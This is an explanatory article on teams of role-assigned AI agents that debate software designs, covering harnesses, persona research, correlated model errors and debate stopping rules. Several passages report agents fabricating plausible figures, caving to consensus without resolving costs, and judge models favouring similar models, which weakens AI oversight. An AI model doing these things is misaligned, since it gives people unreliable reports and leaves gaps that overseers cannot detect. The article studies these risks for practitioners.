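# Software design by debating AI agents with assigned roles, and the risks of unreviewed output

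## What a team of role-assigned agents is

A team of role-assigned agents is a group of AI programs that work on the same task, each with a different assigned role. A user might tell one program to act as a software architect, another as a security specialist and a third as a critic, and ask them for a joint plan. Programmers use such teams to write and review code, and also to decide, before any code exists, what parts a system will have and how they will fit together. Some users have the agents argue over that plan until none of them objects.

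Each program runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On its own it can only produce text, so developers wrap it in ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task. If the model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent is a model running in this loop, which repeats until the model returns a final answer.

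Apart from what the model learned in training, all the information an agent uses must fit in its context window, the text that the model can take into account in one call. These windows are now large. Cursor's *Subagents*, a manual page for a code editor built around agents, lists a setting of 300,000 tokens, enough to hold most novels. Even so, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of the company's coding tool Codex, warns that notes, logs and error messages can pile up in the window, bury the requirements and worsen the model's performance. Giving each agent its own window is partly a remedy for this.

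A role prompt is the part of an agent's instructions that tells it which job or expertise to adopt, and can be as short as a phrase or as long as a page. According to OpenAI's set-up guide, also titled *Subagents*, a Codex user defines a reusable role in a small file with a name, a description and some instructions. The instructions for the sample reviewer begin "Review code like an owner." The role prompt is text in the context window and doesn't change the model, so two agents with different job titles may be the same model with different role prompts.

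In the cases that matter here, the team has to produce a design document, a plan written before the code that sets out a system's parts, data, main trade-offs and interfaces. An interface is the agreed form in which one part passes data or requests to another.

### An example: ranking 500 shares

Suppose an investment firm wants a service that ranks 500 shares from most to least attractive every trading day and proposes trades based on the ranking. Before anyone has written any code, a user at the firm describes the service to a coding tool in a paragraph and asks for three agents. A fourth, the lead agent, hands out the work and collects the results.

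Under its role prompt, the quant (quantitative analyst) focuses on money. It must check whether the ranking would have earned a profit after commissions, how far the firm's own orders would push prices against it, and whether the proposed trades are concentrated in one industry. The data scientist focuses on evidence and must check where the prices come from, whether the history includes companies that later went bankrupt, and whether the ranking still works on years not used to build it. The engineer must keep the service dependable, which means finishing before the market opens, handling late data from a supplier, and recording why the service proposed each trade.

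All three agents receive the same description of the service and the same closing instruction to agree on one design document. Their priorities conflict before any of them has written anything. A more elaborate ranking, for example, might suit the quant's priorities but give the data scientist more to test and the engineer more to keep running.

### Three arrangements behind the word "team"

The easiest way for the user to get something that looks like this panel is to open a single chat and ask the model to play all the parts. One model then writes every line in one context window. The quant's lines are already in that context when the model writes the engineer's reply, and no character can have read a file that the others have not.

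With separate agents, the harness runs three loops. Each starts from its own role prompt, opens its own files and fills its own context window, and it receives the others' work only as messages or shared files. The data scientist can read twenty years of price history and send the engineer one paragraph. This saves space in the engineer's context window, but the engineer cannot see anything the paragraph leaves out.

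Three agents in separate windows can all run on the same model, with the same training and the same gaps in it, and the user can't tell this from their names. Codex lets users give agents display nicknames (OpenAI's samples are Atlas, Delta and Echo), but these change only the label. To use different models, the user has to pick one for each agent from a different developer or family, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models for the quant and one of OpenAI's GPT models for the engineer. The agents then differ in their training as well as in their instructions and reading.

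### Origins in 2023

The idea took its present form in three research systems from 2023. The earliest, *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, closely resembled the share-ranking example. It started with a human's one-line idea, "develop a trading bot for the stock market", and two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. An agent called the task specifier turned the idea into a concrete task. The trader agent then gave one instruction at a time, and the programmer agent answered each with a solution, until the trader declared the task done. A critic, human or AI, could join to choose between proposals. In early runs, agents swapped roles, repeated their instructions, or exchanged messages endlessly, so the researchers added stern lines to the prompts, such as "Never flip roles!"

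*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) modelled a software company that worked through three phases in order: design, coding and testing. Each phase consisted of smaller tasks, and two agents, an instructor and an assistant, discussed each task until they agreed. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on the system, lists seven roles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. The chief executive and the chief technology officer handled design. To avoid overloading the agents with text, the system passed only the solution from one phase to the next, so the programmer received a design decision without the conversation that led to it.

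Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) had the agents in *MetaGPT* exchange documents and diagrams instead of conversing. They compared conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little at every retelling. Five roles worked in sequence. A product manager wrote the requirements; an architect turned them into lists of files, data structures and interface definitions; a project manager distributed the tasks; engineers wrote the code; and a quality-assurance engineer wrote tests. Each agent took the documents its role needed from a shared pool.

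CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT used roles to divide work among agents, and none of them staged a full debate. CAMEL's programmer agent was told never to instruct the trader agent, ChatDev's assistant agents took instructions from an instructor agent, and MetaGPT's agents worked in sequence. *Multi-Agent Systems Meet Large Language Models*, a 2025 overview by Li, Gravina and Fortino, treats debate between agents as a separate technique, meant to improve factual accuracy and reasoning.

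The assembly line has performed poorly with newer models. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran MetaGPT's five roles on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and compared them with four other ways of organising five agents. On data analysis, debugging and extending an existing code library, MetaGPT averaged 34% accuracy, the lowest of the five. A lead with four workers reached 70% and a group of equals 74%. The researchers' own method scored highest, at 80%. MetaGPT was designed for writing new programs from scratch, which these tasks did not test, but the gap is still wide.

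### What coding tools offer in late 2026

Users no longer need a research system to assemble such a team. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described subagents, helpers that a main agent starts and directs, as widely supported across coding tools. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes the February launch of agent teams, in which the helpers also message each other, in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Agent teams remain experimental, and users have to switch them on.

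Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how such a team works. The user describes the wanted team in plain language. The user's session becomes the lead and starts the teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window. A teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. If the user of the share-ranking service told the lead about trading costs earlier, the quant will learn of them only if the lead includes them in that prompt or passes them on later. Teammates can message one another by name and take work from a shared task list. They can also start by drafting plans, which the software now approves without review by the lead. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work and warns that token use, and therefore the bill, grows in proportion to the number of teammates.

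The main tools differ in whether agents can address one another and whether they can run on different models, the two points that matter most for a debate.

| Feature | How agents communicate | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | Teammates message one another and the lead | Claude models only |
| Claude Code subagents | Each returns a result to the main agent; those with names can also message one another | Claude models only |
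| Codex subagents | The main agent waits for all results and combines them | One per agent; OpenAI's examples all use its own |
| Cursor subagents | Each returns a final message to the agent that started it | One per agent, from several developers |

Anthropic says that in Claude Code "in every approach the workers are Claude sessions," so another company's model can take part only as an external tool that Claude calls. OpenAI has also moved towards direct messaging. In July, *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) described a test version of OpenAI's programming interface that lets a model start subagents and exchange messages with them, all on the same model. Where agents cannot message one another, the main agent has to relay their positions between them, and its summaries become part of the argument.

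Few people change the default model settings. A Cursor subagent uses the model of the agent that started it unless someone names another, and a Claude Code teammate uses the lead's model unless a prompt, role file or setting specifies a different one. A user who only types three job titles will therefore usually get agents with separate contexts running on the same model.

*I Let Three AI Agents Argue About My Architecture* records a 2026 session in which Pillai used Claude Code's agent teams to design a website for searching the 15 certification exams of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. Pillai asked for a user-experience designer, an architect and a devil's advocate, the same trio as in Anthropic's sample prompt. The devil's advocate's instructions began "Challenge every assumption" and included a question about whether the chosen hosting platform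 was excessive. The agents read the exam material and worked in parallel for about two minutes, and the lead agent then merged their reports into one design document. The whole session took 3 minutes and 38 seconds.

Pillai credits the devil's advocate with making the design cheaper and simpler. The site would consist of ready-made pages instead of running a server to build them on request, because the exam data change only about once a quarter. It would also use a free search tool inside the browser instead of a paid service, saving about $200 a month. But the architect had already recommended the free tool in its report, with the paid one as a later upgrade. Pillai's timeline contains no step where the agents answered one another. Each reported to the lead, and the lead settled the disagreements, so "argue" describes the finished document better than the process. The design kept the hosting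 platform Pillai had named in the opening prompt, despite the devil's advocate's challenge.

### Why the design matters more than the code

Pillai's session settled much of the design that the site's later code would rely on. How a design comes about matters because a mistaken choice can affect every part that relies on it, whereas a fault inside one function usually stays there, and a programmer can replace the function. In MetaGPT, for example, engineer agents write the classes and functions listed in the architect's document. When the code fails, the engineer agent compares it with the requirements and the system design, so code that faithfully follows a mistaken design can pass this check.

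In the share-ranking service, one ambiguous column heading could make the simulated profits wrong. Suppose the design document gives the ranking table a column called "date". The data scientist means the day whose closing prices went into the ranking, but the engineer takes it to mean the day on which to trade. When the service simulates past performance, it buys on Tuesday morning using prices that nobody knew until Tuesday evening. This inflates the profits, even though each part works as its author intended. By the time someone notices, the storage, the simulation, the trade proposals and the daily report all read that column, so all four have to be corrected.

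Mieczkowski and colleagues measured something similar for the division of work. In one set-up, the lead agent split the task at the start and nobody could revise the split. In another, the agents could add and reassign tasks as they learned more. When everyone knew in advance which functions the library needed, both set-ups succeeded 40% of the time. In debugging, where agents discover what needs doing as they work, the fixed split succeeded 44% of the time and the adjustable one every time. Although a task list is different from a software design, both consist of decisions made early, with little information, that later work builds on.

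Such decisions can also be made before anyone considers them design decisions. The human who proposed CAMEL's trading bot never mentioned social media. The task specifier, prompted to be "creative and imaginative", decided that the bot would trade on the mood of online comments about a share. The trader and the programmer accepted this, and the programmer's first answer was a list of software libraries for reading Twitter, scoring sentiment and fetching share prices.

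## What assigning a role changes

A human quant brings five things to a design meeting: a way of looking at the problem, a habit of checking certain points, knowledge that colleagues lack, software that colleagues can't run, and some power to approve or refuse. "Role" can mean any of these, and a user who types "quant" into a role prompt may expect all five, but the prompt alone supplies only the way of looking at the problem and the habit of checking.

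| Meaning of "role" | What it would give the quant agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and viewpoint | A trader's vocabulary and a habit of putting profit first | The role prompt |
| Checklist of concerns | Reminders to check commissions, the effect of the firm's own orders on prices, and concentration in one industry | The role prompt |
| Private information | The firm's past bills from its broker | Files or messages that only this agent receives |
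| Different tools | A program that simulates past trading | The harness, which controls what each agent can run |
| Authority to decide | A veto over the design document | A rule in the harness that acts on this agent's verdict |

Suppose the data scientist proposes a ranking that replaces half of the top 50 shares every day, and the quant answers that commissions would wipe out the profit. The quant raises this because the user's prompt told it to. If the user gives the engineer that instruction instead, the engineer will probably raise it, since the same model runs both agents and learned about commissions from the same training text. Neither agent knows what this firm's broker charges unless someone supplies the rate. Without it, the quant can only leave a gap or write down a plausible figure that the engineer can't check.

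The user could paste the broker's bills into the quant's prompt, which would tell the quant something the engineer doesn't know. But the bills would help an agent with no title just as much. A sentence such as "you have the final say on costs" achieves less. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) points out that the duties and prohibitions in a role prompt are only prose, with nothing to make them binding. The other agents can ignore the sentence unless the harness stops the design from going ahead without the quant's approval.

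### Expert titles and accuracy

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect that assigning a role makes answers more accurate, though users often open a prompt with a line such as "You are a senior quantitative analyst" for that purpose.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas on six models. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, and four were characters such as a critic and a safety monitor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. On a question from another test, a model with no persona correctly gave the chance that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36. When given a maths expert persona, the same model counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only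 one.

The same personas helped on tasks where style and format matter. A judge model gave higher ratings for writing and for extracting facts from a text, but lower ratings for coding. The safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions but weakens its recall of facts. Several of their models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so the loss may differ in size in current coding tools.

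*Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models, which is a reason to leave them out of a role.

Reviewing is closer to what agents do in a design debate. In *MARS* (2025), reviewer agents commented on an author agent's answer, and a meta-reviewer agent weighed the comments. Giving the reviewers personas such as "conservative" or "aggressive" improved results only on MMLU, and only marginally. Aggressive reviewers often criticised answers that were already right, which could lead the meta-reviewer to wrongly change them. The devil's advocate in Pillai's session carried the same risk because it was told to challenge every assumption.

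Yang and colleagues had a team made up of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, solve competition mathematics problems. They then replaced the three role prompts with one generic prompt, and the division of labour largely disappeared. All three agents gave their own final answer in about 85% or more of first passes through the team, compared with at most 12% when they had roles. Yet without roles, the accuracy of the team's first submitted answer stayed about the same for two models and rose by 5 points for a third.

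Roles did affect what happened after a wrong first answer, because the harness let the team submit an answer to an outside checker only if the third agent approved it. The checker had the solution and returned a hint after each failure. On Google's gemma-4 model, the third agent, prompted to act as a reviewer, approved so rarely that the team submitted 1.27 answers per problem it had first got wrong, compared with 3.20 without roles. It corrected 22% of those problems, compared with 61% without roles. When the team kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, regardless of the reviewer's verdict, its correction rate in a run on 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%. The reviewer's strictness therefore held the team back only because of the approval rule. A software design has no checker that knows the solution, so a strict reviewer might do less harm there.

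### What a checklist adds

Exam questions are a poor test of a checklist because they already contain most of what the model has to consider. Roles do better on design requests, where the model has to work out what to consider.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) tested eight models on requests from logs of real conversations in which users had given a model a role. Each model answered each request with and without the role, and a judge model scored the answers against a list of points written for that request. One user wanted a framework and code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model produced a generic prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the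 data and included a method for explaining each prediction to clinicians. It also warned that the usual treatment, large amounts of fluid, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

The four added words contained no medical or statistical facts, so the model must already have been able to produce all of this, and the role got it to do so. This is the best argument for giving agents roles. If a quant prompt lists commissions, price impact and concentration, the agents will probably discuss all three. An agent without that list might have gone straight to the database.

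The size of the benefit depends heavily on the model. Average scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 percentage points for four Qwen models from Alibaba, by 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but by only 1 for Llama 3.3 and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Every model also became worse at following explicit instructions. The share of answers that obeyed all of them, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, fell by 17 to 30 points. Hu and colleagues found better formatting, but their scores came from a judge model, which can rate an answer higher for looking professional. Ji and colleagues had a program check each rule. In the share-ranking service, the quant might write an excellent section on trading costs and overlook the user's limit of two pages.

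Role-prompted answers also tended to be more detailed, but some of the details were unsupported. The largest Qwen model included unsupported specifics, most often statistics, in 7.3% of its answers with a role. A plausible broker's rate that nobody supplied would be an example.

Job titles are also more useful on a panel if they lead agents to different concerns. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, found that naming an occupation brought the largest gain in diversity and that adding demographic details did little more. In one set-up, models gave fewer opinions per question with a persona (204, against 338 without), but these covered more categories. Three agents with different job titles may therefore raise a wider range of concerns than three without titles, although the study examined opinions rather than design faults. The checklist is also limited to what its author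 thinks to include, so if the user forgets the tax on share purchases, the quant may forget it too.

### How much three reviewers add

Suppose the three agents review the finished design document, and each misses 30% of its faults. If they err independently, meaning that one agent missing a fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, all three would miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the faults.

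Now suppose that the agents share a blind spot containing 20% of the faults, all of which they miss, and that each agent independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all three miss the same 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%, of the faults, which is 202 in 1,000. A fourth agent with the same blind spot would lower this only to 20.0%. The agents' individual scores are the same in both cases, so a user who looked only at those scores could not detect the blind spot.

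The correlation *r* measures the overlap. It is 0 if the reviewers' errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the blind-spot case, any two agents both miss 21.25% of the faults, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, so *r* is 0.58.

Averaging *n* independent opinions divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. If every pair of opinions has correlation *r*, averaging divides the variance only by

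*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Three agents at *r* = 0.6 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent opinions. Adding agents can't raise the number above 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the number measures the loss of independent information and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

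### How often models make the same mistake

The obvious remedy for a shared blind spot is to run the agents on different models. It helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on questions about Colombian law, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

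*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, and the models' mistakes grew more alike as ability rose. They also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after accounting for their accuracy. An engineer agent that reviews the quant's work may therefore be too lenient, even if a different company trained its model.

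More recent studies have measured how whole panels of models perform. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data.

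| Panel | Average *r* | Opinions on paper | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from three developers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |

The rows cover different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons within a single study show more clearly what a different model adds. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 across families. *SynthAVE* reports 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and concludes that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the model family.

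The closest study to a role-assigned panel is Ji's *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which is separate from the persona experiment. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5, judged whether the same evidence supported a claim. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. Ji also rewrote the role prompts several times, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version. Roles on one model can still be useful. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) gave agents different medical specialties, and the panel found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent on all but the smallest model, though they acknowledge that the shared model remains a problem. Adding a second model family is more likely to make the agents' judgments independent than adding a third role.

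Models from different families can still make many of the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Hossain and colleagues found much lower error overlap, 0.07, between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones. Small models make more mistakes, but adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one test set and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first set, however, a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored higher, at 93.3%.

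Forecasting is the task most similar to ranking shares, and the overlap in models' forecasting errors is very high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models, but the trend Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect newer ones to differ more from one another.

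Even an accurate value of *r* doesn't determine how often a fault gets through, because *r* describes pairs of reviewers and a fault gets through only when all of them miss it. Three reviewers who each miss 30% of faults, with *r* at 0.58 for every pair, could all miss the same fault anywhere from 12.5% to about 21% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, when the correlations between pairs implied just over 2%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it fits a blind spot shared across the whole market better than it fits chance.

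A checklist can help agents catch faults that are visible in the document but that none of them thought to look for. It can't supply a fact the agents lack, and Ji notes that discussion cannot add a source that no agent received. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) suggests that giving agents different tools or information might produce a diversity that prompts cannot, but it doesn't test the idea. In the share-ranking service, the user could give the quant the broker's bills, the data scientist a list of companies that have left the market, and the engineer the supplier's record of late deliveries. Each agent could then catch a fault that the other two couldn't see, even if all three ran on the same model.

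## How agents debate until they agree

If only one agent can see a fault, the fault will stay in the design unless that agent's objection reaches the others and survives the discussion. That depends on the rules of the debate, and the instruction "debate until you all agree" provides almost none. It doesn't specify what the agents read, how the harness detects agreement, or what happens to an objection that remains unresolved.

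Du and colleagues (2023) introduced multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answered the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revised their own over several rounds to reach a common answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of the method. Of these, 14 were from 2023 and 70 were from 2025, even though the search ended in July 2025. They count an exchange as a debate only if the agents can make opposing arguments over several rounds. Pillai's session wouldn't qualify, because no agent responded to another.

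### The procedure

Most debates follow roughly the same loop:

1. Each agent receives the task and writes a first proposal without seeing the others'.
2. The harness passes the proposals to the other agents.
3. Each agent criticises the other proposals, answers criticism of its own, and then revises its proposal or adopts someone else's.
4. The harness tests whether the agents agree.
5. If they meet the stopping rule, the harness returns the result. If not, it goes back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

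*ARLArena* (2026) describes a version that also checks for agreement before the debate, and skips the debate if more than half of the first answers match. It uses an odd number of agents to avoid ties. This works for yes-or-no questions, but three agents with three different designs can still tie if each chooses its own.

Many systems leave out the first step. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the agents spoke in turn by default, and the later ones often just polished the first agent's draft. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on a set of multi-step reasoning questions rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. In another version, the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points. In the share-ranking service, if the quant writes first, the data scientist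 and the engineer may spend the whole debate improving the quant's design.

### Who reads what, and who speaks first

In 72% of the set-ups that Motger and colleagues examined, every agent could read every other agent's messages, and in 86% agents received the messages word for word. The alternatives include passing messages along a chain, sending everything through a moderator, and splitting the agents into groups that exchange summaries. Summaries can drop the reasons behind a position. If a moderator reduces two pages from the quant to "prefers daily trading", the engineer can't see the quant's reasons and so can't challenge them.

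Kaesberg and colleagues let agents see only the last two turns, to keep the context short. By the fourth turn, agents can no longer see an objection from the first unless an agent has repeated it.

The agents wrote simultaneously in 47% of the set-ups and took turns in 42%. Taking turns lets an agent respond immediately to the previous speaker, but the first speaker can influence everyone who follows, and few researchers have controlled for this. The harness can shuffle the order in each round. It can also hide who wrote what, as in the Delphi method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where agents vote, see the anonymous results and vote again. Agents with assigned roles would still be easy to identify, since a page about commissions obviously comes from the quant.

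Some debates include agents that don't argue for a position. A judge took part in 38% of the set-ups, a summariser in 22%, and a leader, which manages the discussion, in 17%. One agent can fill several of these roles, as the lead agent did in Pillai's session. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, points out that a judge gives the debate a clear ending but leaves the decision to one model, whose biases then affect the result. One such bias is favouring an answer because of its place in the list.

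In Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, telling agents to be more critical raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.3% to 59.4%. Letting them share their reasoning but not their conclusions lowered it to 51.9%.

### How the harness detects agreement

When the answer is a number or a letter, a program can compare the agents' answers to check whether they agree. Design documents are harder to compare, because two agents can word the same design differently or use the same terms for different designs.

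The method that takes the least computation is to have each agent declare its position. Kaesberg and colleagues had agents say whether they agreed with the previous message, and a program searched the replies for that statement. But an agent can agree with the last message without considering the rest of the design, and a simple search may count "I agree, provided that the budget doubles" as agreement.

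A separate judge agent can read the discussion and decide whether the other agents have agreed. *Finding Common Ground* (Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference on drug policy, with a moderator, two participants and a judge that ruled after each round on whether the participants had agreed. At the real conference, experts had sorted their criteria for a good policy into seven groups. Without the judge, the moderator moved on when the agents had covered only six. When the judge was included, it found the first round incomplete, so the discussion continued. This was a single comparison on models that are now old, and some models made poor judges. GPT-4 graded five rulings by each model, and its average grades out of 10 were 9.6 for Llama 3 70B, 2 for Mixtral 8x7B and 10 for itself.

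The judge can also give a score. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the agreement between the agents' latest positions from 0 to 1 after every round. To decide when the scores justify stopping, Morandi uses a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. It needs two distributions of scores from earlier debates: *f*₀ for debates in which the agents had not converged, and *f*₁ for debates in which they had. After each round, the harness adds up the evidence from all the scores *s* so far:

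Λ = Σ log( *f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*) )

A score that is more typical of agreement raises Λ, and one more typical of disagreement lowers it. The debate ends with "consensus" when Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α), and with "no consensus" when it falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted risk of declaring agreement too early, and β is the accepted risk of missing it. If both are 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71, so the debate stops immediately. With the same distributions, scores of 0.6 and then 0.7 would add 0.90 and 2.14, for a total of 3.04, so the debate would stop after the second round. If Λ reaches neither limit within eight rounds, the harness stops the debate and labels the result "capped".

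These labels show the user whether the agents agreed, clearly disagreed or ran out of rounds, but they are only as reliable as the judge. On MMLU, the judge's scores averaged 0.93 when the agents settled on the right answer and 0.95 when they settled on a wrong one. The test couldn't distinguish these cases and ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions.

### Stopping rules

CSIRO's *Debate-based Cooperation*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, gives two ways to end a debate: after a set number of rounds or when the agents reach consensus. In practice, designers combine several rules, which differ mainly in how they handle unresolved objections.

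| Rule | When the debate ends | What happens to one agent's lasting objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every agent accepts the proposal | It keeps the debate going until the round limit |
| Majority | More than half of the agents accept the proposal | The other agents overrule it |
| Judge's decision | A separate agent chooses or writes the final version, often after a fixed number of rounds | The judge upholds or dismisses it |
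| Round limit | The agents have used up their rounds | A fallback rule decides, or the objection remains open |

Tillmann defines consensus as nobody disagreeing or, better, everyone explicitly agreeing. If silence counts as consent in a review of a long design document, the engineer is counted as accepting every paragraph it never examined. Even when all the agents explicitly agree, they can be wrong, as they were on 23.9% of the initially disputed questions in *From Debate to Decision* (2026).

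Unanimity gives every agent a veto, so almost every system adds a round limit and a fallback rule for cases still unresolved when the limit is reached. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) required unanimity at first but accepted a supermajority of more than 66% once the agents ran out of turns. On a panel of three, two agents make up 66.7%, so this supermajority is the same as a simple majority, and the third agent can delay the decision but can't prevent it.

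When repeated votes ended in ties, Kaesberg and colleagues used a more arbitrary fallback, the first agent's solution. In the share-ranking service, this rule would let the quant win because it spoke first. Morandi suggests sending unresolved cases to a stronger model or a person. For a design, a person is the better choice because the dispute may depend on something only the user can decide, such as the budget.

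None of these rules requires the agents to record overruled objections in the design document, so a user who wants to see them has to ask.

### Two rounds on the share-ranking service

Suppose the three agents write separate proposals, read one another's in full, and have two rounds to reach unanimity.

The quant proposes daily rebalancing, which means trading every day to match the firm's holdings to the new ranking. The data scientist wants to update all the features every night. Features are the numbers used to compute the ranking, such as a share's price change over the past month or a company's debt. The engineer wants to keep running costs below $500 a month, which would pay for only one full update a week.

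In the first round, the quant objects that with weekly updates, Thursday's trades would depend on last weekend's numbers. The data scientist agrees. The engineer answers that full nightly updates would cost $2,000 a month and might not finish before the market opens. The data scientist offers to drop a few features, and the quant accepts this version, but the engineer still objects. If a majority were enough, the debate would end here, two to one, with a service that costs far more than the engineer's limit. Because all three must agree, it goes to a second round, which can end in agreement in several ways.

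The agents may merge their proposals. Features based on prices could update every night, while features based on company accounts, which change only a few times a year, could update weekly. Because the features don't all need the same schedule, the quant gets fresh prices and the engineer gets a smaller bill. But a merger can also include everyone's requests without reconciling them. The document might specify nightly updates, a cheaper weekly mode and a control panel for switching between them, which would require more software than any agent originally proposed.

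One agent may give way, as when the engineer accepts nightly updates "in light of the team's priorities" although nobody has disputed the $2,000 cost or found the money. The final document then specifies nightly updates and doesn't mention the cost. Agents tend to be agreeable. When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents vote by approving as many answers as they liked, 59% of debates ended without a decision because agents often approved everything.

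The agents may also agree on wording that is too vague to settle the dispute, such as "Features will update as often as the budget reasonably allows." The quant and the data scientist can take this to mean nightly, and the engineer can take it to mean weekly. A program that searches for "agree" finds it three times, and a judge sees three agents endorsing the same sentence. Whichever agent writes the code will then decide the update schedule alone. The user can catch this by asking each agent separately how often the features will update and checking whether the answers match.

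Any of these endings can leave daily trading in the design without anyone having worked out what it will cost in commissions.

### Voting against consensus

The user could also have the agents vote on the competing proposals instead of seeking a shared design. Motger and colleagues could identify a formal decision method in 97 set-ups, of which 46% used a majority vote and 21% used consensus.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared consensus with voting by changing only the decision rule. Three agents with automatically generated expert roles debated for up to five rounds. All three ran on the same model, either the small or the large version of Llama 3. Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked towards one answer and stopped as soon as a majority, a supermajority or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they discussed for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule,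 each agent cast a single vote, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

The experiments used three tests of knowledge and three of reasoning. Kaesberg's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), also reports results for a judge that read the agents' final answers after three rounds and wrote its own. The table shows average scores in per cent and omits approval voting because it often failed to produce a decision.

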